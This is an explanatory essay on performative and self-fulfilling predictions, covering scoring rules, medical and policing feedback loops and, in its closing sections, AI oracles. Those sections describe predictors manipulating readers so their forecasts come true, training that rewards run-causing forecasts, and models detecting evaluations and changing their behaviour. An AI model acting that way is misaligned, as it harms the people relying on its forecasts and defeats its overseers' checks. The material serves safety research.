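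Some performative effects are therefore easier to remove than others. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank might account for the effect of its interest rates by forecasting default at each rate. They consider it harder to account for customers who learn that the model exists and change their payment patterns to get a better rating. Another option is to forecast only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention that Covid-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland did this because they expected new public health measures to have little effect on the outcome in that time.

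The bank run is harder still. A central bank could ask how likely a run is with a government guarantee of deposits and without one. But depositors may read both forecasts and rush to withdraw their money because of the one without a guarantee. Making the forecast conditional on the withdrawals themselves would remove this problem, but the central bank would learn only that there will be a run if most depositors withdraw their money.

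Even when conditional forecasts work, people can check only part of them. After the officials impose distancing, nobody sees what would have happened without it. A forecaster who gave the same two numbers for a disease that was about to die out anyway would have an equally good track record. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right about the outcomes of actions people might take after reading it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the outcomes of the other actions.

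### Why ordinary scoring doesn't produce honest answers

A forecaster can exploit the untested part. People usually reward forecasters, and train learned predictors, with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. One example is the Brier score, −(F − y)², where y is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

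−(F − p)² − p(1 − p)

The first term penalises errors and is zero when F = p. The second depends on how unpredictable the outcome is, which the forecaster normally can't change. But if the forecast influences which action people choose, the forecaster can improve the second term by steering them towards an action with a more predictable outcome.

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm. Its numbers could describe two vaccination campaigns, where a door-to-door campaign would end an outbreak with probability 0.5 and a campaign in clinics with probability 0.25. Officials choose the campaign with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads them to go door to door and expects a score of −0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the door-to-door campaign a probability of 0.2 leads them to choose clinics and expects a better score, about −0.19. The false forecast halves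 the chance of ending the outbreak, and nobody discovers that it was false because officials never try the door-to-door campaign.

Other standard scoring rules have the same problem as the Brier score. Boeken and colleagues proved that when a forecast can influence the choice of action at all, no ordinary scoring rule reliably makes correct forecasts the best strategy, apart from trivial rules that give the same score whatever happens. In some cases a forecaster does best by misreporting even the action that people go on to take.

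They offer two solutions, each with drawbacks. One is to pay the forecaster mainly according to how well things turn out for the officials, with a small bonus for accuracy. If ending the outbreak is worth 1, going door to door is worth 0.25 more on average than using clinics, so the forecaster can't gain by lying if the bonus is at most 0.2. But the officials need to know in advance roughly how much the actions differ in value, and the forecaster now has a stake in the outcome.

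The other is to estimate the unpredictable part, p(1 − p), from repeated outcomes and remove it from the score. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering people towards an outcome that is easier to predict. But a forecaster that lies about the door-to-door campaign still earns a perfect score, because the forecast for clinics was right. Being honest about both campaigns becomes the only best strategy if officials sometimes run each of them, including the one they expect to do worse. Boeken and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be hard in practice to justify the assumption that a forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

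### Choosing between correct forecasts

In all the earlier examples, a forecaster who knew enough about the system could work out the correct forecast or discover that there wasn't one. In the bank run, a forecaster who knows exactly how every depositor will respond knows that either 0.05 or 0.98 would be correct if published. More data about the bank can't settle which to publish, because both numbers follow from complete knowledge of it.

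When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the choice between them may depend on the forecaster's preference or on an accident of history, such as whether retraining started at 0.2 or 0.4. With a learned predictor, it may depend on the training method, which can favour whichever self-fulfilling forecast is easier to get right.

If a forecaster publishes 0.98 for 50 such banks and 49 of them suffer runs, the track record looks excellent. It doesn't show that nearly all of the banks would have been safe if the forecaster had published 0.05. To discover that, someone has to ask what would have happened if the forecaster had published a different number. Accurate medical predictors can do harm in a similar way.

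A central bank could privately ask the forecaster for a table showing each probability of a run it might publish and the probability that would result. For two of the published numbers, the two probabilities match, so either forecast would be correct. The central bank would choose 0.05 because it doesn't want a run. The table contains all the relevant knowledge of the system, and the choice comes from the central bank's aims. If depositors also saw the table, they might react to it instead of the published number, and its entries might no longer be right.

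Ideally, Oesterheld and colleagues would want a very capable AI predictor not to consider how to influence the world. Failing that, they would want it to choose correct forecasts that lead to good outcomes over those that lead to bad ones. They also suggest using such a system only where a single forecast is correct and its outcome is desirable, which would exclude the bank run.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a related disagreement about how to treat performative effects. It discusses Khosrowi's contrast between an appraisal view, on which these effects are potentially useful, and a mitigation view, on which forecasters should try to counteract them by modelling how people will respond. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility and the second may mean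 losing real benefits.

The bank run makes the mitigation view hard to defend as a way of keeping values out of forecasts, because a forecaster who has modelled the depositors perfectly must still choose between two correct forecasts. The worry about credibility remains, because if depositors learn that the forecaster picks 0.05 for being reassuring, they may stop believing it, and it is correct only while they believe it.

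## When a predictor's track record justifies relying on it

People who know nothing about a forecaster's methods can still check how often it has been right. They trust thermometers, medicines and mechanics on much the same basis. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that scientists can justifiably trust computations they can't follow, provided these are reliable.

### Computational reliabilism

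Humphreys pointed out that nobody can check every step of a large simulation. If justified belief required checking every step, people could hardly ever be justified in believing a large simulation's result. Durán and Formanek drop that requirement. They build on process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Their version, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

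Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

Goldman's theory requires the process to be reliable, but doesn't require anyone to have reasons for thinking so. This doesn't much help someone decide whether to trust a predictor, because an unreliable one can look the same from outside. Durán and Formanek therefore add that scientists must be able to defend the methods they used to judge the simulation reliable, but admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

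Durán and Formanek name four sources of reasons to rely on a simulation. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations accurately and that its results match measurements. They can check whether models built in different ways agree, as researchers did with two simulations of influenza in Italy. They can look at which computing methods have worked or failed before. They can also ask experts, although Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak support on its own.

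There are no human-written equations to check a learned predictor's output against, so the case for relying on it depends more on comparing its forecasts with what happened. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning but warns that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He means that a reliable algorithm tends to give true results, including in cases that haven't come up yet. A coin that has landed heads on all ten of its tosses may still be no more likely to land heads than tails on the next one.

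A track record is therefore evidence of reliability rather than reliability itself. It justifies relying on the next forecast only if three premises are true:

1. Coming cases resemble past ones.
2. The forecasts did not produce the outcomes in the record.
3. The user can tell when the predictor is outside its competence.

### Whether coming cases resemble past ones

Suppose a predictor has forecast correctly whether a river would flood in each of 300 independent storms. If it fails with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is

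(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a predictor fails independently in each case with probability *p*, its chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.01. After 300 cases without a failure, statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. The same calculation gives a limit for other numbers of cases.

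| Independent cases without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If only 3 of the 300 storms were extreme, the limit for extreme storms is 63%. A predictor that got half of all extreme storms wrong would have a one in eight chance of getting those three right. To bring the limit for extreme storms down to 1%, the town would need 299 of them without a failure, which would take about 30,000 storms at the same frequency.

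The figure of 1% remains correct for future storms as long as the mix of storms stays the same. But suppose the predictor never fails in ordinary storms and fails in half of the extreme ones. It fails in 0.5% of all storms when one in a hundred is extreme, but the same predictor fails in 25% if the climate changes so that half are extreme.

The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 forecasts came from ten epidemics, 30 from each, and the forecasts in an epidemic tended to succeed or fail together, the record would be closer to ten cases than to 300. The limit would then be about 26%.

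Ordinary storms are also evidence about extreme ones, because water runs downhill in both, but drawing that inference requires knowledge of rivers. The predictor's record in the 297 ordinary storms can't by itself establish that it will work in extreme ones. AI weather models, for example, forecast ordinary weather very well but do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes.

Durán similarly points out that algorithms may be reliable only in some places. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched the best judgement of local doctors, despite its success in the American market. This disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong, and Durán also notes reports that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. Still, a hospital in Seoul had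 little reason to assume that American results would hold there.

Durán's most striking example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that, however accurate the network was, Wu and Zhang still were not justified in believing that anyone was a criminal, because nothing in criminology connects crime with the shape of a face.

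That conclusion seems hard to reconcile with reliabilism. If the network really did keep identifying criminals correctly among new people in new countries, a reliabilist would seem bound to say that its results justify belief. A better objection is that nobody had good reason to expect the network to keep succeeding. Scientific knowledge helps people judge whether a pattern in one set of photographs will appear in the next. It supports extending the record at least some way for the river, but not for the faces.

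### A medical model that stays accurate by doing harm

People who keep monitoring a predictor's accuracy may still not notice if it starts doing damage, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

In the paper's main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects and experts advise using it less, so the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats only the patients who don't benefit from it.

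The usual measure for such models is AUC. Here it is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of survival to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An example with invented numbers shows what happens to AUC. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. For comparison, suppose a second model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack so that doctors can start them on a drug that halves the risk, and that 100 people are at high risk and 100 at low risk.

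| | Before doctors use the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with slow-growing tumours who survive | 70 | 70 |
| Patients with fast-growing tumours who survive | 50 | 30 |
| AUC of the cancer model | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| High-risk people who have a heart attack | 40 | 20 |
| Low-risk people who have a heart attack | 10 | 10 |
| AUC of the heart model | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Using the cancer model leads to 20 more deaths, yet its accuracy improves because the two groups of patients now differ more. The heart model becomes less accurate because it prevents 20 heart attacks, which leaves its two groups more alike. A hospital that kept models when their accuracy rose and dropped them when it fell would keep the harmful cancer model and drop the helpful heart model.

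Another common check is calibration, which compares the forecast probabilities with how often the outcome happens. This would reveal that something had changed with the cancer model, which forecast that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive when only 30% did. But the heart model loses its calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in the setting they studied, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to anyone's outcome. Losing calibration is therefore a sign that a model has had an effect, but it doesn't show whether the effect was good.

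Retraining, the standard remedy, would make the harm harder to find. The cancer model would learn to forecast 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 30% of those patients would survive. The forecast would then help bring about the outcome it predicted, like a forecast of a bank run that causes the run. The model would be as well calibrated as when the hospital adopted it, and its AUC would be higher.

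The proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one feature with two values and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. There, people can work out whether a model did harm from three facts: whether the outcome it predicts is good or bad, which of the two treatment policies the hospital had, and whether the AUC rose or fell. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that gives some randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such a trial measures what happens to patients rather than whether the forecasts come true.

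Treatments also improve, and relying on a model can prevent a hospital from discovering this. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to decide who may have ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital rules out patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improved enough to save those patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show it, because none of them would have received the treatment.

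A forecast can spoil the evidence even without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which the forecast affects only how the outcome comes about. For example, a forecast of death may lead doctors to stop treating a patient who would have died anyway. The forecast is right and has done no harm, but the doctors cannot learn from the death whether further treatment would have worked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that models should give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, although this leaves them less data to learn from.

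### Patrols that find the crime they look for

Forecasts can also distort a track record by determining which outcomes people observe. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated police in Oakland, California, using PredPol, a program that forecast where crime would occur, to look for drug offences. In the simulation, the program kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained mathematically why this happens.

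In a thought experiment, one officer patrols two neighbourhoods, A and B, and an urn of coloured balls represents the crime records, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day someone draws a ball and the officer goes to the neighbourhood of that colour. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. More balls for a neighbourhood lead to more visits, which lead to more discovered crimes and more balls.

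Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would send the officer to B about 52% of the time. But in the model, B's share of visits approaches 100%. If the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the shares settle at values that depend on the initial records and luck.

Ensign and colleagues also used estimates of daily drug offences in the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. The busier one should have received 57% of the patrols, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the problem, because people report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. When the model weighted these reports the same as police discoveries, the researchers' formula put the share at about 60%, which is still too high.

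A police chief who judged the program by whether officers found crime where it sent them would be satisfied with it, even if it hadn't changed the amount of crime anywhere. The program changed where officers were present to record crime, so they never recorded the crimes it failed to predict in the other neighbourhood.

The correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed is to discard some of the discoveries. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the program ignores 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. The crimes that remain arrive in these proportions:

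A: 0.9 × 0.1 × (crime rate in A)
B: 0.1 × 0.9 × (crime rate in B)

The effect of the patrols cancels out, leaving the ratio of the true rates. In the simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the right division of patrols. The method works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go and residents report it equally well everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) adds that the method suits programs trained on arrests but may not apply to those that also use data such as the weather, holidays and the locations of bars.

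*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of the main findings from later research. In a randomised trial by Brantingham and colleagues, the racial makeup of arrests didn't differ significantly between days when human analysts chose the areas to patrol and days when an algorithm did. But the trial didn't examine where patrols would concentrate after long use, so it doesn't refute the feedback argument. Akpinar and colleagues, using synthetic data modelled on Bogotá, found that relying on victims' reports doesn't remove the bias, because victims in some districts report fewer of the crimes they suffer.

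Semsar and colleagues also simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared predictive programs with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers to areas with many recorded crimes. Both produced feedback loops, which suggests that the fault can arise whenever police use the crimes they find to decide where to look next, with or without machine prediction. The predictive programs were fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse over a longer period. In some cases the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, the reverse of what earlier studies had found.

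### Whether users can tell when a predictor is outside its competence

Even a good predictor sometimes fails, and a user who anticipates the failure can do something else. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* describes two conditions for having this kind of control over a scientific tool, both adapted from earlier work on weapons that select their own targets. Tracking requires that the tool's behaviour respond to the field's standards and that scientists can establish that it does. Tracing requires that at least one scientist can follow how the tool reached its result, in terms the field accepts. Scientists have more control when they meet these conditions more fully.

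Networks sometimes take shortcuts that break the tracking condition. For example, a network may identify scans that show cancer by using information in the image that has nothing to do with the disease. Its record will be excellent as long as that information and the disease occur together. If the network is then used at a hospital whose scans lack that information, it will fail, but its answers will look the same as before.

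Reliabilists can accept the tracking condition more easily than the tracing condition, since they hold that people needn't follow the predictor's steps. People can also test for shortcuts without tracing those steps. They can cover part of a scan and see whether the answer changes, though they first have to suspect the right part. Weather researchers learned about their networks in a similar way, by disturbing the starting state.

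Another safeguard is to check a predictor against a different method. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers should trust opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks, and that they then have little need for methods they can interpret. In this field, an opaque method is still useful alongside the methods that check it because it is faster. Astronomers published an image of a black hole in 2019 from observations made in 2017, but the observations from 2018 took until 2024. They could let a fast network process all the data and use slower methods to check part of it.

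A second forecast is more useful when it is independent of the first. Two weather networks trained on ERA5 might both forecast a moderate cyclone because ERA5 understates the strongest winds. A physics-based model is a better check on either network because it is less likely to make the same mistake.

When there is no second method, users have only their experience of the predictor to go on. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people working with opaque AI in medicine and war should think of themselves as handlers, like those of working dogs, rather than as users. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning, but a handler learns what the dog can do and remains responsible for what happens when they work together. Wood accepts that machines differ from dogs in many ways and offers the comparison as a starting point.

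He also distinguishes trust that a system is capable and reliable (trust in performance) from trust that it is sincere and ethical (moral trust). A targeting system might hit enemy vehicles every time without taking account of civilians nearby. Its record of hits would support trust in its performance but not moral trust. More generally, a track record covers only what someone chose to score.

The comparison with dogs is more helpful for thinking about responsibility and training than about spotting failure. A handler can often see that a dog is tired or confused, and people have had thousands of years to learn the signs. A predictor that gives a single probability may show no such sign when conditions change. Handlers also learn from small mistakes in training, whereas someone who relies on a flood forecast may discover the predictor's first serious failure only during a flood.

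Some warnings are easy to automate. In the tank example, a program could raise an alarm whenever someone set a target other than 100, because the predictor had no data on other targets. That alarm would have caught the case in which the target was 110 and the tank overflowed. It would miss a change that doesn't appear in the predictor's inputs, such as a crack halfway up the side, so someone has to know enough about tanks to look for cracks.

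### AI forecasts of world events

AI systems now compete with people at forecasting politics, economics and conflict. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, the Guardian reported that September. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests language models on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. The institute reported in October 2025 that the best models still did worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and projected that the models would catch up around late 2026. These results are a year old and AI has advanced quickly since, so they don't show who is ahead now. But a government considering these systems would still have to examine the same three premises even if an AI won every tournament.

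Future cases may not resemble those in the track record, because tournaments consist largely of questions that resolve within months, while governments most need help with rare disasters. Suppose a system gives each of 20 possible wars a 1% chance, when the true chance is 5%. If the wars are independent, there is a 36% chance that none happens and the forecasts look fine. The system could also top a tournament while understating the risk of war fivefold, because the error barely affects its average score. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for saying 1% instead of 5% is (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016 per question, which is less than the penalty for saying 55% instead of 60% about an ordinary election.

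The questions aren't fully independent either. One unexpected ceasefire could settle a dozen questions about troops, oil prices and elections, so a record of several hundred questions may contain far fewer separate tests.

The premise that the forecasts did not produce the outcomes is easier to defend for now, as long as few people with power act on them. It would become doubtful once governments acted on them. Suppose a system gives many border disputes a 30% chance of turning into war, which is accurate while nobody acts on the forecasts. Governments then start sending mediators whenever the forecast is above 20%, and mediation halves the risk, so war follows in only 15% of these disputes. The system now looks badly calibrated, although it has helped to prevent half of the wars. If its developers keep retraining it, the forecast will swing between 15% and 30%, much as the epidemic forecast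 did when officials acted on a threshold.

If governments respond by mobilising troops instead, the forecasts could make war more likely, and the system might then appear to have understated the risk. Governments can't tell which of these will happen from a track record built while nobody acted on the forecasts. That record can still alert them to a danger, because it is evidence about what happens when nobody acts, but they need separate evidence about what their response will do.

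Governments could try to get this evidence the way van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for hospitals, by withholding a random selection of forecasts from decision-makers and comparing the results. This might work for questions that come up often, such as those about unemployment or crop yields. Few governments would withhold a warning of war, and wars are too rare for them to learn much if they did.

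Acting on the forecasts would also give other people a reason to tamper with them. If a country decided where to send troops by consulting a system that reads the news, a neighbour planning to invade could plant reassuring stories. The neighbour would have little to gain from misleading the same system in a tournament. The system's tournament record would therefore contain few such attempts and be poor evidence of how well it resists them.

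To tell when the system is outside its competence, government analysts could compare its forecasts with those of experienced people and investigate large disagreements. This works only while the two sets of forecasts are independent. If the system takes the human forecasts as an input, or the people see the system's answer before giving their own, the forecasts will tend to agree even when both are wrong.

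### Reliance without understanding

Suppose a town has a flood predictor that has made no errors, even in several hundred extreme storms. The river has no dams or gates, so the forecasts can't affect how high the water rises. The town knows what range of rainfall the predictor's record covers and has instruments that warn when a storm exceeds it. The person on duty is then justified in believing the forecast. They may still be unable to explain why the river floods or to say what would happen if the town built houses on the meadow upstream.

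People can therefore be justified in relying on a predictor without understanding the system it predicts. Reliabilists can accept this, because Durán and Formanek set out to explain when people are justified in believing a result, which is only one of the things people want from science. Understanding a system also doesn't always justify relying on one's own predictions about it. Someone who understands why the tank swings should still trust a well-tested program over their own guess about the level at step 13.

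But the town does need to know some things it can't learn from the forecasts: which storms are in the record, that the forecasts don't affect the river, and when a storm is outside the range of those in the record. Similarly, a hospital that wants to learn whether its cancer model is doing harm has to know which patients its doctors used to treat. People can know these facts about where a record came from without understanding rivers, tumours or neural networks in any depth. Without these facts, they can't distinguish the flood predictor from the cancer model, because both have excellent scores.

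## Whether an AI predictor could steer the system it predicts

The hospital's cancer model did harm because of how doctors used it. Nothing in its training favoured forecasts that shortened lives. In other predictors, the training or goals learned during it could favour forecasts that push events in a particular direction.

This possibility matters because a machine that only predicts has long seemed a safe way to use very capable AI. Researchers call such a machine an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that even an oracle would be difficult to control, because people act on its answers. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company whose prediction machine might manipulate the world to make its forecasts come true.

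A system built only to predict could steer outcomes in three ways. It could settle by accident on one of several correct forecasts. Its training could reward forecasts whose effects made them accurate. Or it could have aims of its own and choose forecasts that serve them. In the bank run, where 0.05 and 0.98 would both be correct forecasts, any of the three could lead to a published forecast of 0.98, which would almost certainly ruin the bank.

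### Settling on a forecast by accident

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that retraining and several similar procedures lead to correct or nearly correct forecasts under suitable conditions. When more than one forecast is correct, the starting point can determine which one retraining reaches.

They give their own version of a bank run, in which a published probability F makes the true probability

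F − 1.5(F − 0.1)(F − 0.6)(F − 0.9)

The correct forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining moves any forecast below 0.6 towards 0.1 and any forecast above 0.6 towards 0.9. A forecast stays at 0.6 only if it starts exactly there, because a small error near 0.6 grows by about 22% each round. Two forecasters with the same information about the bank could start at 0.59 and 0.61, and only the second would end up making a run probable.

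Oesterheld and colleagues think this kind of accident could be safer than letting a predictor choose between correct forecasts to improve its score. Such an accident doesn't make a good outcome likely, but the training doesn't counteract people's attempts to reach one by starting from a different forecast.

A predictor might also make self-fulfilling forecasts without knowing much about itself. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a response to Demski's story, John Maxwell distinguished a predictor that models itself in detail from one that has only a rough outside view of itself. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that the rough view can be enough if the predictor's model of the world includes extremely accurate predictors. If it had learned that forecasts from machines like itself come true, it might treat its first guess as evidence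 that the guess is correct.

### Training that rewards the effects of forecasts

Accidents favour neither of the bank's two correct forecasts, but selection for accuracy does. The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which gives

0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the forecast 0.05
0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the forecast 0.98

The forecast that causes the run has less than half the error of the one that doesn't, because frightened depositors are more predictable than calm ones. Suppose a company publishes a run probability of 0.05 for a hundred such banks and 0.98 for another hundred, then keeps whichever version of its predictor had the lower error. If the banks are independent, there is about an 89% chance that it keeps the version that causes runs, even if nobody at the company wants a run. That version leads to about 98 runs on average, compared with about 5 for the other.

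The argument assumes that the effects of forecasts feed back into training. If a predictor is trained once on an archive of old bank records, training can't reward it for causing bank runs, since its forecasts can't change the archive. Even continual training on new results need not reward a forecast for its effects. In gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, the adjustment after a forecast F and an outcome y depends on F − y. This moves the forecast closer to the outcome, but ignores how a different forecast would have changed that outcome. Comparing whole versions of the predictor by their results does include this influence, because each version's results reflect the effects of its forecasts.

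Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this difference in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They asked a program to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the program predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other stopped varying at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next error, so it lowers the total expected error over the two steps if that variance is larger than 0.25.

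With ordinary gradient descent, the program didn't exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This often led the learners to make the false prediction, although the measure of error hadn't changed.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. They tried to prevent this by repeatedly moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. The results show that developers can introduce the problem by changing how they select models, even without changing the models' task. They don't show how often real predictors have an opportunity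 to influence what they predict, because the researchers built that opportunity into every test.

Selection for accuracy can also favour a forecast that isn't correct. Let *s* be the slope of people's response, meaning how much the true probability changes for each unit of change in the forecast. For squared error, the best-scoring forecast F, unless it is 0 or 1, differs from the true probability by

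s × (F − 0.5)

If each change in the forecast moves the true probability by a tenth as much, the error is at most five percentage points. With a steeper response, the error can be much larger. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, the predictor minimizes its expected squared error by announcing that a run is certain. A run then happens 94.6% of the time, and the expected squared error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of either 10% or 90%.

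The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that forecasters can't influence the event they predict. Boeken and colleagues note that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed rules that discourage manipulation in a model with two outcomes and audits. Oesterheld and colleagues also found rules for two outcomes that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a correct one, provided the designer knows how strongly people can respond to the forecast. No such rules exist for three or more outcomes. Even with two, the rules penalise errors at some probabilities exponentially more than errors at others, and they still score some correct forecasts higher than others.

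Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed a different solution in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Their counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would read the answer. To train it, people occasionally hide an answer at random and score only the hidden ones, so the oracle can't raise its score by influencing readers. But because its answers assume nobody reads them, publishing one can still make it wrong, as with the forecast of 0.9 for the epidemic with the cautious public.

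### A predictor with aims of its own

Training for accuracy favours the bank run only because the run is easier to predict. If frightened depositors caused a run 90% of the time instead of 98%, the forecast 0.9 would have an expected error of 0.09, and training would favour the forecast 0.05. A predictor that aimed to cause runs would publish the higher forecast in both cases. It might also publish false forecasts, even though this would worsen its score.

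LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates how the goal of predicting accurately could give a predictor a reason to influence the outcome. A footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup could predict that Brazil will lose, and then lose on purpose. An oracle could make its predictions come true through its answers, by influencing the people who read them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways current training might produce unintended aims. Models learn to imitate people, including people who want power or fear death. Developers then reward answers for their effects on human evaluators, which can teach a model to please those evaluators. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a related danger that applies even to a predictor without aims. If asked to continue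 a document, the predictor might correctly infer that another AI system would have written it, and produce what that system would say.

A track record can't show which route produced a forecast, because a forecast of 0.98 gets the same score whether it came from an accident, selection or an aim. Developers could learn more by restarting training from a different forecast, or by changing a simulated bank so that runs on it are harder to predict, and checking whether the predictor's answer changes. But a predictor with aims might behave differently during the experiment. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can already detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

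### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues offer the most developed plan for blocking these routes. Their July 2026 paper sets out requirements and a mathematical argument for a system called Scientist AI, but doesn't report a working one. Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that designs AI meant to be safe by construction.

Bengio and colleagues plan to start with the training data, using a program to separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from claims that people have made. If the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the program records as fact only that the society said so. The predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true by weighing all the evidence. They intend this to teach the predictor to explain what people write instead of imitating it, so that it doesn't take on the writers' aims.

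Developers then use consequence-invariant training, in which they never reward or select a predictor for the effects its forecasts have on the world. They train the predictor to give the probability that follows from a fixed set of data and a starting set of beliefs. They must not choose between versions by comparing their errors after the forecasts are published, the way the company did with its two hundred banks. They can use later records of what happened to the banks only as data for a new round of training.

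The predictor may still forecast its own effects. Bengio and colleagues treat a published forecast as an intervention, an action that sets the number from outside. If a good forecaster publishes a 0.98 probability of a run on a bank, that is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. Setting the forecast to 0.98 is no evidence about the bank's past, but it changes what depositors do next. The predictor therefore has to estimate quantities such as how likely a run would be if the forecast were set to 0.98.

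A separate program, the scaffold, uses these answers to decide what to publish. It searches for numbers that would still be correct after publication and finds 0.05 and 0.98. It then chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as choosing the forecast with the lower risk of harm. If no forecast would stay correct, it can publish the one that comes closest, but even that one may be far off. In the epidemic where officials act on a threshold of 1/2, every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5.

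The scaffold can also withhold a forecast. It uses the predictor to estimate how much publishing the forecast, compared with staying silent, would raise the log-odds of a harm the designers have named. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If silence leaves the chance of a run at 0.05, publishing 0.98 raises the log-odds from about −2.9 to 3.9, an increase of 6.8, so the scaffold would withhold that forecast under any reasonable limit. Publishing 0.05 leaves the log-odds unchanged. This rule assumes that silence is the cautious choice, which would be false for a flood warning. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

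### How far the safety argument goes

The scaffold relies on the predictor to recognise harm, so a predictor that consistently underestimated harm could defeat it. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce one. Their main theorem states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

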